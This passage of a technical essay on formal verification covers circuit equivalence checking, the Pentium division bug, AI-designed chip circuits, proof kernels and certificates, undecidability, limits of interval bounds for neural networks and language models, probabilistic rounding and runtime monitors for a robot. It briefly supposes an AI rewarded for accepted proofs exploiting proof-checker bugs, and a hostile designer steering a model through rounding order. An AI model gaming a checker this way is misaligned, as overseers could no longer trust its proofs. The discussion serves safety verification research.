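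The theorem doesn't establish that the source program computes the right formula, and it doesn't apply to a program that reads outside an array. It also doesn't cover the code inside library functions, the tools that turn assembly code into a finished program, or the processor.

### Comparing two circuits

Chip designers write a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and design software turns it into logic gates. When a person or an AI system changes a circuit, an equivalence checker can compare it with a reference version. The checker gives both circuits the same inputs and connects each pair of outputs to an XOR gate, which returns 1 if they differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes any of these XOR gates return 1. If it proves that there is none, the circuits agree on every input. If it finds one, it returns that input to show where the circuits differ.

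For example, the carry from adding three bits a, b and c is 1 when at least two of them are 1. The reference circuit might compute "a and b, or b and c, or a and c". A version that shares gates with the rest of an adder computes "a and b, or c and (a XOR b)". The two agree on all eight inputs. Simplifying the formula to "a and b, or c" gives the wrong carry when c is 1 and the other two bits are 0, and the solver would return that case.

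For large circuits, the checker looks for wires in one design that always carry the same value as wires in the other. It proves these matches one at a time, working from the inputs towards the outputs. This works well when the new circuit is only slightly changed from the old one.

Multipliers are difficult because two correct designs may have almost no internal structure in common. A multiplier produces one partial product for each pair of input bits, and designers can add these in very different arrangements. Without matching wires, the solver has to handle the whole circuit at once. One classic method represents each output as a decision diagram, a kind of compressed truth table. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle output bit of a multiplier grows exponentially with the number of input bits.

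Algebra often works better. If each wire carries the number 0 or 1, then "x and y" is the product xy, and "x XOR y" is x + y − 2xy. A half adder adds two bits and produces a carry c = xy and a sum bit s = x + y − 2xy, so

2c + s = 2xy + x + y − 2xy = x + y

A checker can verify a multiplier without a reference circuit. It starts with the number that the multiplier's output bits represent and substitutes backwards through the circuit, cancelling terms along the way. If it ends with exactly the product of the two inputs, the circuit is correct. However, some fast adders make the intermediate expressions grow enormously before anything cancels, so the checker has to recognise those adders and treat them separately.

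### Proving a divider correct

In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor was found to divide some numbers incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The relative error is about 500 billion times the unit roundoff of 64-bit arithmetic, so every error bound in the earlier sections would have failed on that chip. Intel offered replacements and took a charge of $475 million.

The Pentium worked out quotients in base 4, one digit at a time, using the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step it chose a digit q and replaced the remainder r with

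4r − qd

where d is the divisor. The method relies on an invariant, that r never exceeds two thirds of d in size. If that holds before a step, 4r is at most 8d/3, and some digit always brings the new remainder back within the limit. After n steps, the quotient is then within (2/3)/4ⁿ of the exact value.

The chip looked up q in a table, using the leading digits of the remainder and the divisor. Some cells that should have held 2 held 0. Suppose d = 1 and r = 0.65, so that 4r = 2.6. The digit 2 leaves a remainder of 0.6, which is within the limit. The digit 0 leaves 2.6, and the quotient stays too small even if every later digit is 2.

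A proof can show that the digit in each cell of the table preserves the invariant for every remainder and divisor that can lead to that cell. The condition is linear, so it is enough to check the corners of each cell's region. The proof must also account for the chip reading only the first few digits of the remainder. Random tests are a poor substitute because the bad cells affected only about one in nine billion random divisions.

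Equivalence checking alone might have missed the fault, because the two circuits would have given the same output for every input if the reference design had contained the same faulty table. Researchers therefore use theorem provers to show that a floating-point unit returns the correctly rounded result. J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved this for the division program of AMD's K5 processor in the mid-1990s. David Russinoff later did the same for multiplication, division and square roots on the AMD K7, and John Harrison verified floating-point algorithms at Intel.

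### Circuits designed by AI

In 2025, Google DeepMind described a small change that its AI system AlphaEvolve had made to a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to code and keeps those that score well. Google gave it the Verilog code for a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplier, with the goal of reducing the circuit's area and power without changing its function. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code to remove unnecessary bits. Google's TPU designers validated the rewrite, and it went into the design of a future chip.

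Google's account doesn't give enough detail for anyone else to check the change. Google says any proposal must pass "robust verification methods", but not whether the designers proved equivalence for all inputs or relied partly on simulation. The account also omits the circuit and the amount of power saved. The benefit may have been slight, since the ordinary design software found the same improvement independently at a later stage.

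Removing one output bit from a multiplier can cause an error that random tests are unlikely to find. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers lies between −16,256 and 16,384, but a signed 15-bit number goes up only to 16,383. Exactly one of the 65,536 possible input pairs, −128 × −128, therefore needs a sixteenth bit. A circuit without that bit would return −16,384 for this pair and the right answer for all others. A thousand random tests would miss the fault more than 98% of the time, whereas an equivalence checker would find it at once.

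If the network never uses −128 as a weight, the smaller circuit is correct for that network. The designer can tell the checker to ignore that value, but the equivalence then holds only if no weight is −128, and someone has to make sure that this is true of every program for the chip.

Designers can avoid the problem by letting the AI system choose only among circuits that are already known to be correct. NVIDIA did this with PrefixRL, which designs adders. The slow part of adding two binary numbers is working out the carries. PrefixRL's circuits describe each block of digits by two bits: g is 1 if the block produces a carry by itself, and p is 1 if it passes on a carry from below. A higher block (g₁, p₁) and the lower block next to it (g₂, p₂) combine into

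(g₁ or (p₁ and g₂), p₁ and p₂)

This operation is associative, unlike floating-point addition, so every way of grouping the blocks gives the right carries. The grouping affects only the circuit's size and speed, and PrefixRL searches by trial and error for groupings that make it small and fast. NVIDIA reported in 2022 that one of PrefixRL's 64-bit adders was 25% smaller than a commercial tool's at the same speed, and that NVIDIA's Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Algebra shows that the addition is correct, but the figures for size and speed come from design software. Neither covers faults from manufacturing or from the chip's aging.

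### Small checkers and certificates

In proof assistants such as Rocq, Lean and HOL Light, the small trusted checker is called the kernel. Only the kernel can accept a theorem, so a bug in a program that searches for proofs can't cause a false theorem to be accepted.

HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines of code. Rocq's is much larger because its logic is richer, and researchers who set out to verify it counted roughly one critical bug a year. These bugs are usually obscure, so an honest user is unlikely to run into one. A capable AI system that is rewarded for every accepted proof might find one, which is a good reason to check important proofs with a second, independent kernel.

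A certificate gives the same protection to a solver that has no kernel. Suppose a verifier has to prove that x ≤ 2.001, given that

x + y ≤ 3, x − y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0

A solver that works in floating point returns two multipliers, 0.5000001 and 0.4999999. The checker multiplies the first inequality by the first number and the second by the second, then adds the results in exact fractions:

x + 0.0000002y ≤ 2.0000002

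Since y is at least 0, x is at most 2.0000002, which proves the claim. The solver's multipliers differ slightly from the ideal values, which are both 0.5, but the proof is still exact because any nonnegative multipliers give a true inequality. The solver's rounding can therefore only weaken the bound. MIPVerify's false proofs, described earlier, arose because it accepted the solver's result without such a check.

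Certificates can be very long. When a solver proves that a logical formula can't be satisfied, it can write out every intermediate conclusion for a separate program to check. One such proof, from 2016, took up 200 terabytes. The checker's task is still simple, and researchers have proved some of these checkers correct.

### An AI-written proof and what it rests on

Murray wrote the machine-checked proof of his theory of rounding in neural networks largely with AI. He developed the ideas in discussion with Claude Code and ChatGPT, first as ordinary mathematics and then as a formal proof in Rocq. He directed the work and checked the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself. AI also wrote the Python program that generates certificates for particular networks.

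The kernel has checked only part of what a user relies on.

| Part | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Proofs of the numbered results | Rocq's kernel |
| Definitions and theorem statements | Murray's own reading |
| Ten axioms about the spectral norm | Standard mathematics |
| Certifier, about 2,000 lines of Python | Tests and an audit |
| Rounding in the software that ran the networks | Tests |
| Extension to chips that replace subnormals with zero | A proof on paper |

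An axiom is a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, so one false axiom can make every theorem worthless. For example, Murray assumes that a matrix has the same norm when its rows and columns are swapped. This is true of the spectral norm but not of every norm. Suppose the norm were the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) would have norm 2, but swapping its rows and columns would give norm 1. The axiom would then imply that 2 = 1, and Rocq could use that contradiction to prove any statement.

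Murray's axioms are all true of the spectral norm, so they can't contradict one another in this way. A single command lists the assumptions a Rocq theorem depends on. For Murray's results, it lists some or all of sixteen assumptions, ten of them his and six from Rocq's standard library. Defining the spectral norm in Rocq and proving its properties would remove his ten.

The larger gap is in the Python program. The theorem guarantees that a certificate is right if the program calculates every bound according to the theory, but nobody has proved that it does. Murray tested the program's exact-arithmetic part against an earlier certifier that has a formal proof, and the results matched on three image networks. He had no such certifier to test the parts that deal with rounding against, so he relied on careful auditing. He leaves extracting a version directly from the Rocq proof to future work.

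Murray's Rocq development follows Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI must not write the proof checker, since people wrote Rocq's kernel. The AI-written Python program breaks the rule, because it determines which inputs receive a certificate and so is also a checker. Anyone who relies on those certificates has to trust the program.

### Cheaper proofs and the right statement

Formal proofs have taken a great deal of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of C code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. Such proofs have usually needed a team of specialists, but Murray, the sole author of his paper, formalised every numbered result in it, including the rounding error of the method that bounds the spectral norms. One project can't show how much labour AI saves in general.

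Changing a few lines of a controller can break its proof, so engineers tend to leave formal verification until the design is settled, or skip it. If an AI system can repair the proof overnight, engineers can require a proof for every revision.

A proof that takes less work to produce can still prove the wrong statement, and people make such mistakes even without AI. Two tasks in the first version of NeuroCodeBench concerned a lunar lander. Someone had left the exponents out of the numbers that limited the inputs, so no input met the conditions. Any claim about the lander's behaviour was then trivially true, and a perfect verifier would have declared the lander safe. Two other tasks had an inequality the wrong way round. Manino and colleagues corrected all four.

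A proof assistant would catch some errors of this kind. An earlier published proof that verifying neural networks is NP-complete needed a condition that forces an input x between 0 and 1 to be close to 0 or 1. With ReLU and a small number ε, it used

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

Manino and colleagues point out that every x from 0 to 1 satisfies this condition. At x = 0.5, for example, both terms are 0. They replace it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only at 0 and 1. Rocq would have rejected the step that relied on the original condition, because that step is false. In the lunar lander tasks, by contrast, the claim as written was true, so no proof checker would have rejected it.

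An engineer who receives an AI-written proof can test the statement without reading the proof. The first test is to find a realistic starting state that satisfies all the assumptions. This test would have exposed the lander's missing exponents. The second is to add a fault to the design on purpose, such as making the robot brake too late, and ask for the proof again. If the checker still accepts the theorem, the statement is too weak.

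## Recognise when no useful bound can be had

When a verifier keeps returning "unknown", the engineer has to decide whether to run it for longer or change the problem. More computation can tighten a loose bound, but it can't help if the true range of outcomes is already as wide as the bound. For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no general method exists.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, nearby starting states move apart exponentially. Suppose the distance between them grows as e^t, with t in seconds. An uncertainty of 10⁻⁹ then reaches 1 after 9 × ln 10, or about 21 seconds. Each extra decimal digit of initial accuracy extends the forecast by only ln 10, or about 2.3 seconds. A sensor a million times as accurate therefore extends it by less than 14 seconds.

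An engineer can test for chaos by simulating a few runs from almost identical starting states. If the runs separate about as fast as the enclosure grows, a better verifier will not help. If they stay close together, the method is too loose, perhaps because of wrapping.

Feedback often solves the problem. If a controller reads its sensors every 0.01 seconds, the error grows by only 1% between readings, and the controller can correct it each time. A plant that is chaotic on its own can therefore be easy to verify with a good controller.

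Even without feedback, it may be possible to prove where a chaotic system stays without predicting its path. The standard example is a simplified model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

x′ = 10(y − x)
y′ = x(28 − z) − y
z′ = xy − (8/3)z

Small differences in this system grow on average at about e^(0.9t). But let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). In the rate of change of V, all the products of different variables cancel:

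V′ = (16/3)(361 − (z − 19)²) − 20x² − 2y²

This is negative everywhere on the sphere of radius 40 around that point, so a state inside the sphere can never leave. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and holds for all time, although nobody can predict where in the sphere the state will be in a minute.

Warwick Tucker proved much more around 2000. Computer pictures show the Lorenz system settling onto a butterfly-shaped set, the Lorenz attractor, but rounding errors could have made them misleading. Tucker looked at the points where paths cross a horizontal plane. He covered the relevant part of the plane with small rectangles and used interval arithmetic, rounded outwards, to enclose where each rectangle lands at its next crossing. All of these enclosures fell inside the covered area, which makes that area an invariant. He also bounded how much the motion stretches each rectangle, which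 proved that the system is chaotic. Paths that pass close to the origin slow down without limit, so he handled those with a formula instead of time steps.

Each of Tucker's enclosures only has to contain the trajectories until the next crossing, so the exponential growth never accumulates. The same approach can prove a machine safe if the unsafe region lies outside the invariant set, but it can't prove where the machine will be at a particular time.

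### What undecidability rules out

The reachability problem is to decide whether a machine can ever enter an unsafe state. No algorithm can solve it for all hybrid systems, which combine separate steps with continuous motion, because a hybrid system can imitate a computer. It can store a whole number n as a position x = 2⁻ⁿ. Halving x adds 1 to the number, doubling x subtracts 1, and the number is zero when x = 1. Marvin Minsky showed that two such counters and a list of instructions are enough to run any program. If "the program has finished" counts as the unsafe state, a perfect reachability checker could determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

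The theorem rules out a single method that works for every design. It doesn't imply that any particular design is impossible to verify, and the robot's proof, for example, took only a few lines. An engineer who can choose the design can choose one that has a proof. The construction also needs impossibly exact physics, since the machine has to distinguish 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ from 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹ to tell the number 1,000 from 1,001.

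A running search gives no reliable sign that a question is undecidable, because a search that will never end looks just like one that needs another hour. The usual remedies are to limit the length of the run or to supply an invariant, which reduces the question to checking a single step.

### Deciding up to a tolerance

Questions about a single step can be undecidable too. Algorithms can decide whether any formula built from sums and products of real numbers is true, but no algorithm can do this if the formulas can also include sine. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sine can express problems about whole numbers that no algorithm can solve in general.

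Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, recover most of what an engineer needs by asking for slightly less. Their algorithm takes a formula in which every variable has a bounded range, and a tolerance δ. It returns one of two answers:

- the formula is true, or
- the formula is false if every inequality has to hold with δ to spare.

Suppose the formula states that a safety margin is positive throughout a range. An algorithm can compute the minimum margin over that range to within δ/2. If the result is above δ/2, the true minimum is above zero and the formula is true. Otherwise the true minimum is at most δ, so the formula is either false or true by at most δ.

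This fixes the endless search from the section on enclosures, where plain intervals could never prove that x(1 − x) is at most 0.25 on [0, 1]. With δ = 0.001, the algorithm stops and returns the second answer. It also returns that answer for the false claim that x(1 − x) is at most 0.24, so the second answer can mean either that a property is false or that its margin is too small. For a limit of 0.3, the margin is 0.05 and the algorithm must return "true". If an engineer sets δ below the margin that the design is supposed to have, the ambiguity doesn't matter, because the design needs work in either case.

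The algorithm always finishes, but it can take exponential time. Every variable, including time, must have a bounded range, so the algorithm can't directly prove that a machine is safe for ever. It can still check a proposed invariant over a bounded region.

*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver based on this idea. When asked whether a violation exists, dReal either proves that there is none or reports that there is one if every inequality is loosened by δ. It can also write out a proof for a theorem prover to check, so dReal need not be in the trusted base.

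### Problems that take too long

Some problems are decidable but can take too long to solve in practice. Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard because networks can encode logic puzzles. The condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 from the previous section forces an input x to be 0 or 1, and for such inputs the inequality a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1 means "a or b or not c". A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore quickly solve every puzzle made of such conditions, which most computer scientists believe no method can do.

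The number format can make verification harder still. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić showed in 2021 that verifying quantised networks, which calculate with short integers, is PSPACE-hard when the property to be proved can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Researchers generally think its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

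That result covers integer arithmetic, which some people use to avoid rounding trouble, but it depends on letting the length of the numbers grow. A problem description can specify million-bit numbers in a few characters. If every number has 8 bits, a counterexample is short and anyone can check it by running the network once, so deciding whether one exists is in NP.

Both theorems concern the worst networks anyone could construct, so they don't show that a particular cruise controller will be hard to verify. Engineers can recognise exponential growth by timing the verifier on smaller versions of their question. If it takes one second with 20 uncertain neurons, and each further neuron doubles the time, it would take about 35,000 years with 60. A faster computer won't help much, but it might help to use a smaller input range or retrain the network so that fewer neurons are uncertain.

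### Networks that intervals cannot verify

Interval propagation is fast but limited in precision. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a true claim about those points that interval analysis cannot verify.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Let the points be −2, 0 and 2, and let the network's output be positive for the middle point and negative for the others. This network works:

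y = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The output y equals 1 − |x|, so it is positive whenever x is between −1 and 1. For x in [−a, a], interval propagation puts both ReLU terms in [0, a] and y in [1 − 2a, 1]. It can therefore prove that y is positive only if a is below 0.5, although y is positive for every a below 1. The bound is loose because of the dependency problem. Interval propagation treats the two ReLU terms as independent, but they can't both be large.

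A differently built network can do better. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function, so a suitable network exists for a = 0.99, for example. They also prove that no single network works for every a below 1.

The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output). Take points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. Mirman and colleagues prove that if there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), intervals can't verify any such network for all inputs within α of each point. The threshold is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. This holds even though some one-hidden-layer networks are correct at every distance below 1. The output has to change direction repeatedly, and each change needs another neuron, which stays active from there on. The slopes of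 these neurons largely cancel in the true output, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes.

Mirman and colleagues think these results help explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem seems too weak to explain much of that gap, because it guarantees failures only close to the boundary between labels. The other theorem allows a wide margin but doesn't apply to deep networks.

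Both theorems also assume a single pass of interval arithmetic over the whole range. In the example, splitting the range at x = 0 gives the exact answer, and so does linear bound propagation without any splitting. Linear bounds aren't always exact, though. For x and y in [0, 1], the larger of the two is y + ReLU(x − y), which is never above 1, but the linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Baader and Vechev, with Mark Müller and Yuhao Mao, showed in 2024 that for every ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately gives inexact bounds on some input box. Splitting avoids this limit too, but takes exponential time in the worst case.

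### An argument about large language models

In 2024, researchers on the online forum LessWrong debated whether enclosures could ever work for large language models. *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) had proposed projects including a library with provable bounds on the behaviour of all popular machine-learning methods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered to bet that nobody would build that library with nontrivial bounds by the end of 2026. His reasons included nondeterministic GPUs and varying floating-point formats.

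Omohundro declined to bet, saying that the projects should happen, not that they would. He replied that nondeterministic hardware isn't a problem for proofs, because a proof only needs an enclosure of the output that doesn't overlap the unsafe region and doesn't have to simulate the hardware. He also thought the floating-point formats were all precisely defined.

He is right about the principle, and the γₙ bound is an example, since it holds for every order of addition. But a precisely defined format isn't enough, because the chip may truncate sums in ways the manufacturer doesn't document, as the tests of GPU matrix units showed.

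Another commenter objected that for language models in actual use, such as Llama 3.1 405B running in 8-bit floating point, the intervals would "blow up massively" and become vacuous. A rough calculation supports this. That model has 126 layers. If each layer can double the deviation, as in the eight-layer example in the section on deviation bounds, an error in the first layer can grow by a factor of 2¹²⁶, or about 10³⁸. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, an initial error of 10⁻¹³ would become about 10²⁵. Each further layer requires one more bit of precision, much as each further 2.3 seconds of a chaotic system requires one more decimal digit. The bound on the probability of the next word would run from 0 to 1 and so give no information.

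The commenter's evidence was that interval bounds already become too wide to be useful for tiny models on toy tasks. The commenter conceded that the cause in those cases was weights that implement the intended algorithm imperfectly, not rounding.

Omohundro answered that there are better methods than plain intervals, such as tracking correlations, branch and bound, and AI theorem provers like Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which he said could find the true bound. The commenter replied that tracking all the correlations takes exponential time, and that the true bound may be useless too. The commenter thought someone who controlled the order of every addition in a large model could steer it into dangerous behaviour. If so, the statement that rounding can't make the model dangerous is false, and no theorem prover can prove it.

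Nobody in the thread demonstrated such an attack. Small rounding differences do change what language models write, but the changed text isn't necessarily dangerous. Better provers would help only if the bound is loose, because they can remove its slack but not the real variation in the model's behaviour.

### Treating rounding errors as random

The commenter concluded that anyone using such a model must assume that rounding errors are effectively random rather than chosen by an adversary. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, worked out how much this assumption improves the bound.

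The improvement comes from cancellation. If n errors of size u all have the same sign, they add up to nu. If a coin toss decides each sign, the total is typically about √n × u. For a sum of 10,000 terms, that is 100u instead of 10,000u.

A bound has to allow for bad luck, so it can't claim the full factor. In the version that Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, quotes, the error of a sum of n products is at most about λ√n × u times the sum of their magnitudes, except with a probability of roughly

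2n × e^(−λ²/2)

For n = 10,000 and a failure probability of one in a million, λ must be about 6.9. In 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is then 14.5 times smaller than the worst-case bound. The table gives both bounds for n = 10,000, as multiples of the sum of magnitudes. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format common in AI, with a wide range and few digits.

| Format | Unit roundoff | Worst case | Errors assumed random |
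|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.0006 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 2⁻¹¹ | 131 | 0.40 |
| Bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 8.5 × 10¹⁶ | 16 |

The assumption improves the half-precision bound from useless to poor, but the bfloat16 bound is still vacuous. The assumption also does little to offset the growth of error with depth. If every layer doubles the deviation, making the first error 14.5 times smaller offsets the doubling in fewer than four of the 126 layers.

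### When the randomness assumption fails

The theorem requires each error to average zero, whatever the earlier errors were. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so this is never literally true. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) acknowledges an old objection that such analysis is futile because rounding errors don't behave like random variables. Shi points out that running the same program on the same input gives the same errors every time, so "one in a million" is not a failure rate over repeated runs. The model is plausible when the last digits of the inputs are well mixed, but it fails for structured inputs such as a long list of identical numbers, whose errors repeat.

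The robot's wheel counter from the first section is an example of this. Once the count sticks at 2²⁴, every error has the same size and direction, and after 10,000 more pulses the robot's computed position is wrong by a metre. Connolly (2021) calls this stagnation in *Stochastic Rounding*.

GPU matrix units that truncate break the zero-average assumption in another way. If all the products are positive, truncation can only lower the total, so the error grows in proportion to n. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) also warns that the assumption may not hold in practice.

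Engineers can make the assumption true by using stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random and favours the nearer number. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that its errors average zero whatever the earlier errors were. At 2²⁴ the robot's count would stay the same or rise by 2 with equal probability, so on average it would rise by the correct amount. After 10,000 pulses the typical error would be 100 pulses, or 1 cm instead of 1 m.

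With stochastic rounding, the failure probability describes real random choices, so it holds even for inputs that an attacker picks, provided the attacker can't predict the random bits. Two details weaken the guarantee. A single stochastic rounding can be wrong by up to 2u instead of u, which *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) allows for in its bounds. Real hardware also uses only a few random bits. With two bits, the probability of rounding up must be a multiple of one quarter, so the hardware might always lose an increment worth a tenth of a gap. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) shows that this biases the errors, although bounds that grow with √n may still be possible for some algorithms if those bounds account for the bias.

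For ordinary rounding, the random model is more useful for finding bugs than for proving safety. Shi's tool, numoracle, uses it to decide how far a GPU kernel's output may reasonably differ from a reference. Programmers usually pick that tolerance by hand, and some choices are too loose to be meaningful. One test in the Liger-Kernel library allows an absolute difference of 10,000. In Shi's main tests, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. On one GPU it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. For a safety argument, the appropriate mode is the one that drops the assumption that rounding errors average zero and uses worst-case bounds.

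How safe it is to assume that errors are random depends on who designed the network. The commenter called the assumption reasonable for language models in current use, where few people would expect the errors to be coordinated. But Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order of addition, and a hostile designer could choose weights that make the errors add up instead of cancelling. Omohundro wants proofs because he doesn't trust the AI system that produces the design, and the assumption is weakest in that situation.

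### Proving something smaller

Omohundro conceded in the same thread that bounding a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may not be fruitful. He would apply the scheme from the first section to something smaller that the model writes, such as a program, a control policy or a simple network, and leave the model itself unproved. If the model can't supply the proof, he argued, it "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

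This avoids most of the obstacles in this section. The model's 126 layers don't matter if the machine's controller is a single formula or a network of a few hundred neurons. Engineers can also ask the model for a design that is easy to verify, with a generous margin and an invariant.

The commenter replied that applying the approach to every potentially dangerous use of AI would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after massive effort on verification. Neither side offered evidence about how large the disadvantage would be. The objection is convincing for tasks that need the large model's judgement at every moment, since a small program can't replace it. It is much weaker for the robot, cruise control or aircraft advice, where small controllers already do the job and researchers have proved some of them safe.

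Run-time overrides, such as the control barrier functions mentioned earlier, offer a compromise for physical machines. The large model can choose every action, and the machine loses performance only when the override intervenes. The override needs a formula that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. The robot's formula is Tv ≤ p, but nobody has a formula that identifies harmful legal advice.

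## Compare the model with the machine that was built

The robot's safety proof assumes that its brakes decelerate it by at least 4 m/s². Someone has to measure the brakes and then justify using the same figure for stops that nobody has measured.

### Where the numbers come from

Each physical assumption needs its own evidence, and each can become false after the robot leaves the workshop.

| Assumption | Usual evidence | What can make it false |
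|---|---|---|
| Braking is at least 4 m/s² | Measured stops with different loads and floors | Water, worn pads, a heavier load |
| Distance readings are within 1 cm | Manufacturer's tolerance, calibration | Dirt on the sensor, a knock |
| The controller decides at least every T seconds | Timing analysis of the program on its processor | An extra task that slows the program |
| Velocity is within 0.1 m/s of the command | Tests of the motors | A weak battery, slipping wheels |
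| Nothing stands between the robot and the wall | A plan of the site | A parked trolley |

Engineers normally set a limit well outside the range they measured. Suppose the deceleration in 50 test stops averages 5 m/s², with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.2. The assumed minimum of 4 is then five standard deviations below the average. If the values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, only about one stop in 3.5 million falls below it. But 50 stops are too few to check the bell shape that far from the average. Without that assumption, Cantelli's inequality gives the best general bound, which is at most 1/(1 + 5²), or one stop in 26, and even that assumes the average and spread are exactly right.

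Physics can help engineers decide what to measure. A robot that brakes through its wheels on a level floor can't slow down faster than 9.8 m/s² times the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the floor, so braking at 4 m/s² requires a coefficient of at least 0.41. The engineers therefore have to measure the floor as well as the brakes.

### Conformance testing

In conformance testing, engineers compare recorded runs of the real machine with the model's predictions. For each run, they:

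1. record the starting state, the commands and the later sensor readings;
2. compute the model's reachable set from that start, and widen it by the sensor error;
3. check that every reading lies inside the set for its moment in time.

A single reading outside the predicted set proves that the model or the assumed sensor error is wrong. If every path the real machine can take stays inside the predicted sets, and those sets avoid the wall, the machine will avoid it too, even if the model doesn't reproduce any path exactly.

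A longer recording can reveal a fault that a shorter one misses. If the model allows braking between 4 and 6 m/s², a robot that brakes from 2 m/s should cover 28 to 32 cm in the first 0.2 seconds. With a faulty brake that delivers only 3 m/s², it covers 34 cm. The measured distance is the difference between two readings that can each be wrong by 1 cm, so the test has to accept anything from 26 to 34 cm and may miss the fault. After 0.4 seconds, the model allows 33 to 48 cm and the faulty robot has covered 56 cm, so the test detects the fault with the same sensor.

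A model that allows every possible motion would pass every conformance test but would be useless for proving safety. Engineers whose model fails a test can widen its ranges until the recorded runs fit, provided they also redo the proof. Lowering the minimum braking to 3 m/s², for example, lengthens the stopping distance from 50 to 67 cm. They then need new runs to test the new range, because they chose it to fit the old ones.

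### What 3,000 successful trials show

If each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance of 3,000 independent trials without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. After such a run, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At the same confidence, n trials without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, so a limit of 1 in a million requires about three million trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

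For a robot that stops 1,000 times a day, a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 allows an average of one failed stop a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If the likely cause of failure is a badly made brake pad, which makes a robot fail every time, then 100 stops by each of 30 robots count as only 30 trials, not 3,000, and up to 9.5% of the robots could have bad pads. The same problem affects the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from the first section, where ε was the chance that the model is wrong at any one step. At 100 decisions a second, the robot makes three million decisions in just over eight hours, but these are far from three million independent trials because the floor and the brakes hardly change in that time.

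As with the self-driving car in the first section, the limit applies only to the tested conditions, so 3,000 stops on a dry floor provide no statistical evidence about a wet one. Omohundro accepts this kind of evidence for non-critical uses that resemble the tests and have no adversary.

### Monitors that run on the machine

Engineers can also keep checking the assumptions after deployment. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer designed ModelPlex mainly for this purpose, though it also supplied the formula described earlier for verifying a neural network. Its monitors run on the machine, and each makes a different comparison.

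A controller monitor compares each command with the control envelope before the command reaches the motors. If the command is outside the envelope, the monitor substitutes a fallback, such as full braking. This catches a bad command in time, as long as the fallback works.

A model monitor checks whether the plant model allows the change between the previous sensor readings and the latest ones. For instance, the robot's speed must fall by at least 4 m/s every second while it brakes. ModelPlex derives these conditions from the model and proves that they are sufficient. As long as the monitors report no violation and the sensors are accurate enough, the safety theorem applies to the actual run so far. But a model monitor can detect a departure from the model only after it has happened.

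Another monitor, the prediction monitor, checks in advance that the machine would still be safe if the plant strayed from the model by a stated amount before the next check. The engineers need evidence to justify that amount.

### When a monitor acts too late

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and starts to brake 50 cm from the wall, the latest moment the model allows. The floor is wet, so it slows at only 2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the model monitor measures a speed of 1.8 m/s, where the model allows at most 1.6 m/s, and raises the alarm. By then the robot has 31 cm left and needs 81 cm to stop. To stop in time, it would have to slow at 5.2 m/s², but the usual fallback is full braking, which the robot is already doing.

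A useful fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed, and it needs enough distance to stop the robot. A clamp that grips the track might deliver 4 m/s² even on a wet floor. If the ordinary brakes fail completely, the robot travels 20 cm before the check and another 50 cm after the clamp closes. It therefore has to begin braking 70 cm from the wall instead of 50 cm, plus the distance it travels while the clamp closes. Briefly testing the brakes five metres from the wall would reveal worn pads even earlier, but it would not reveal a puddle just in front of the wall.

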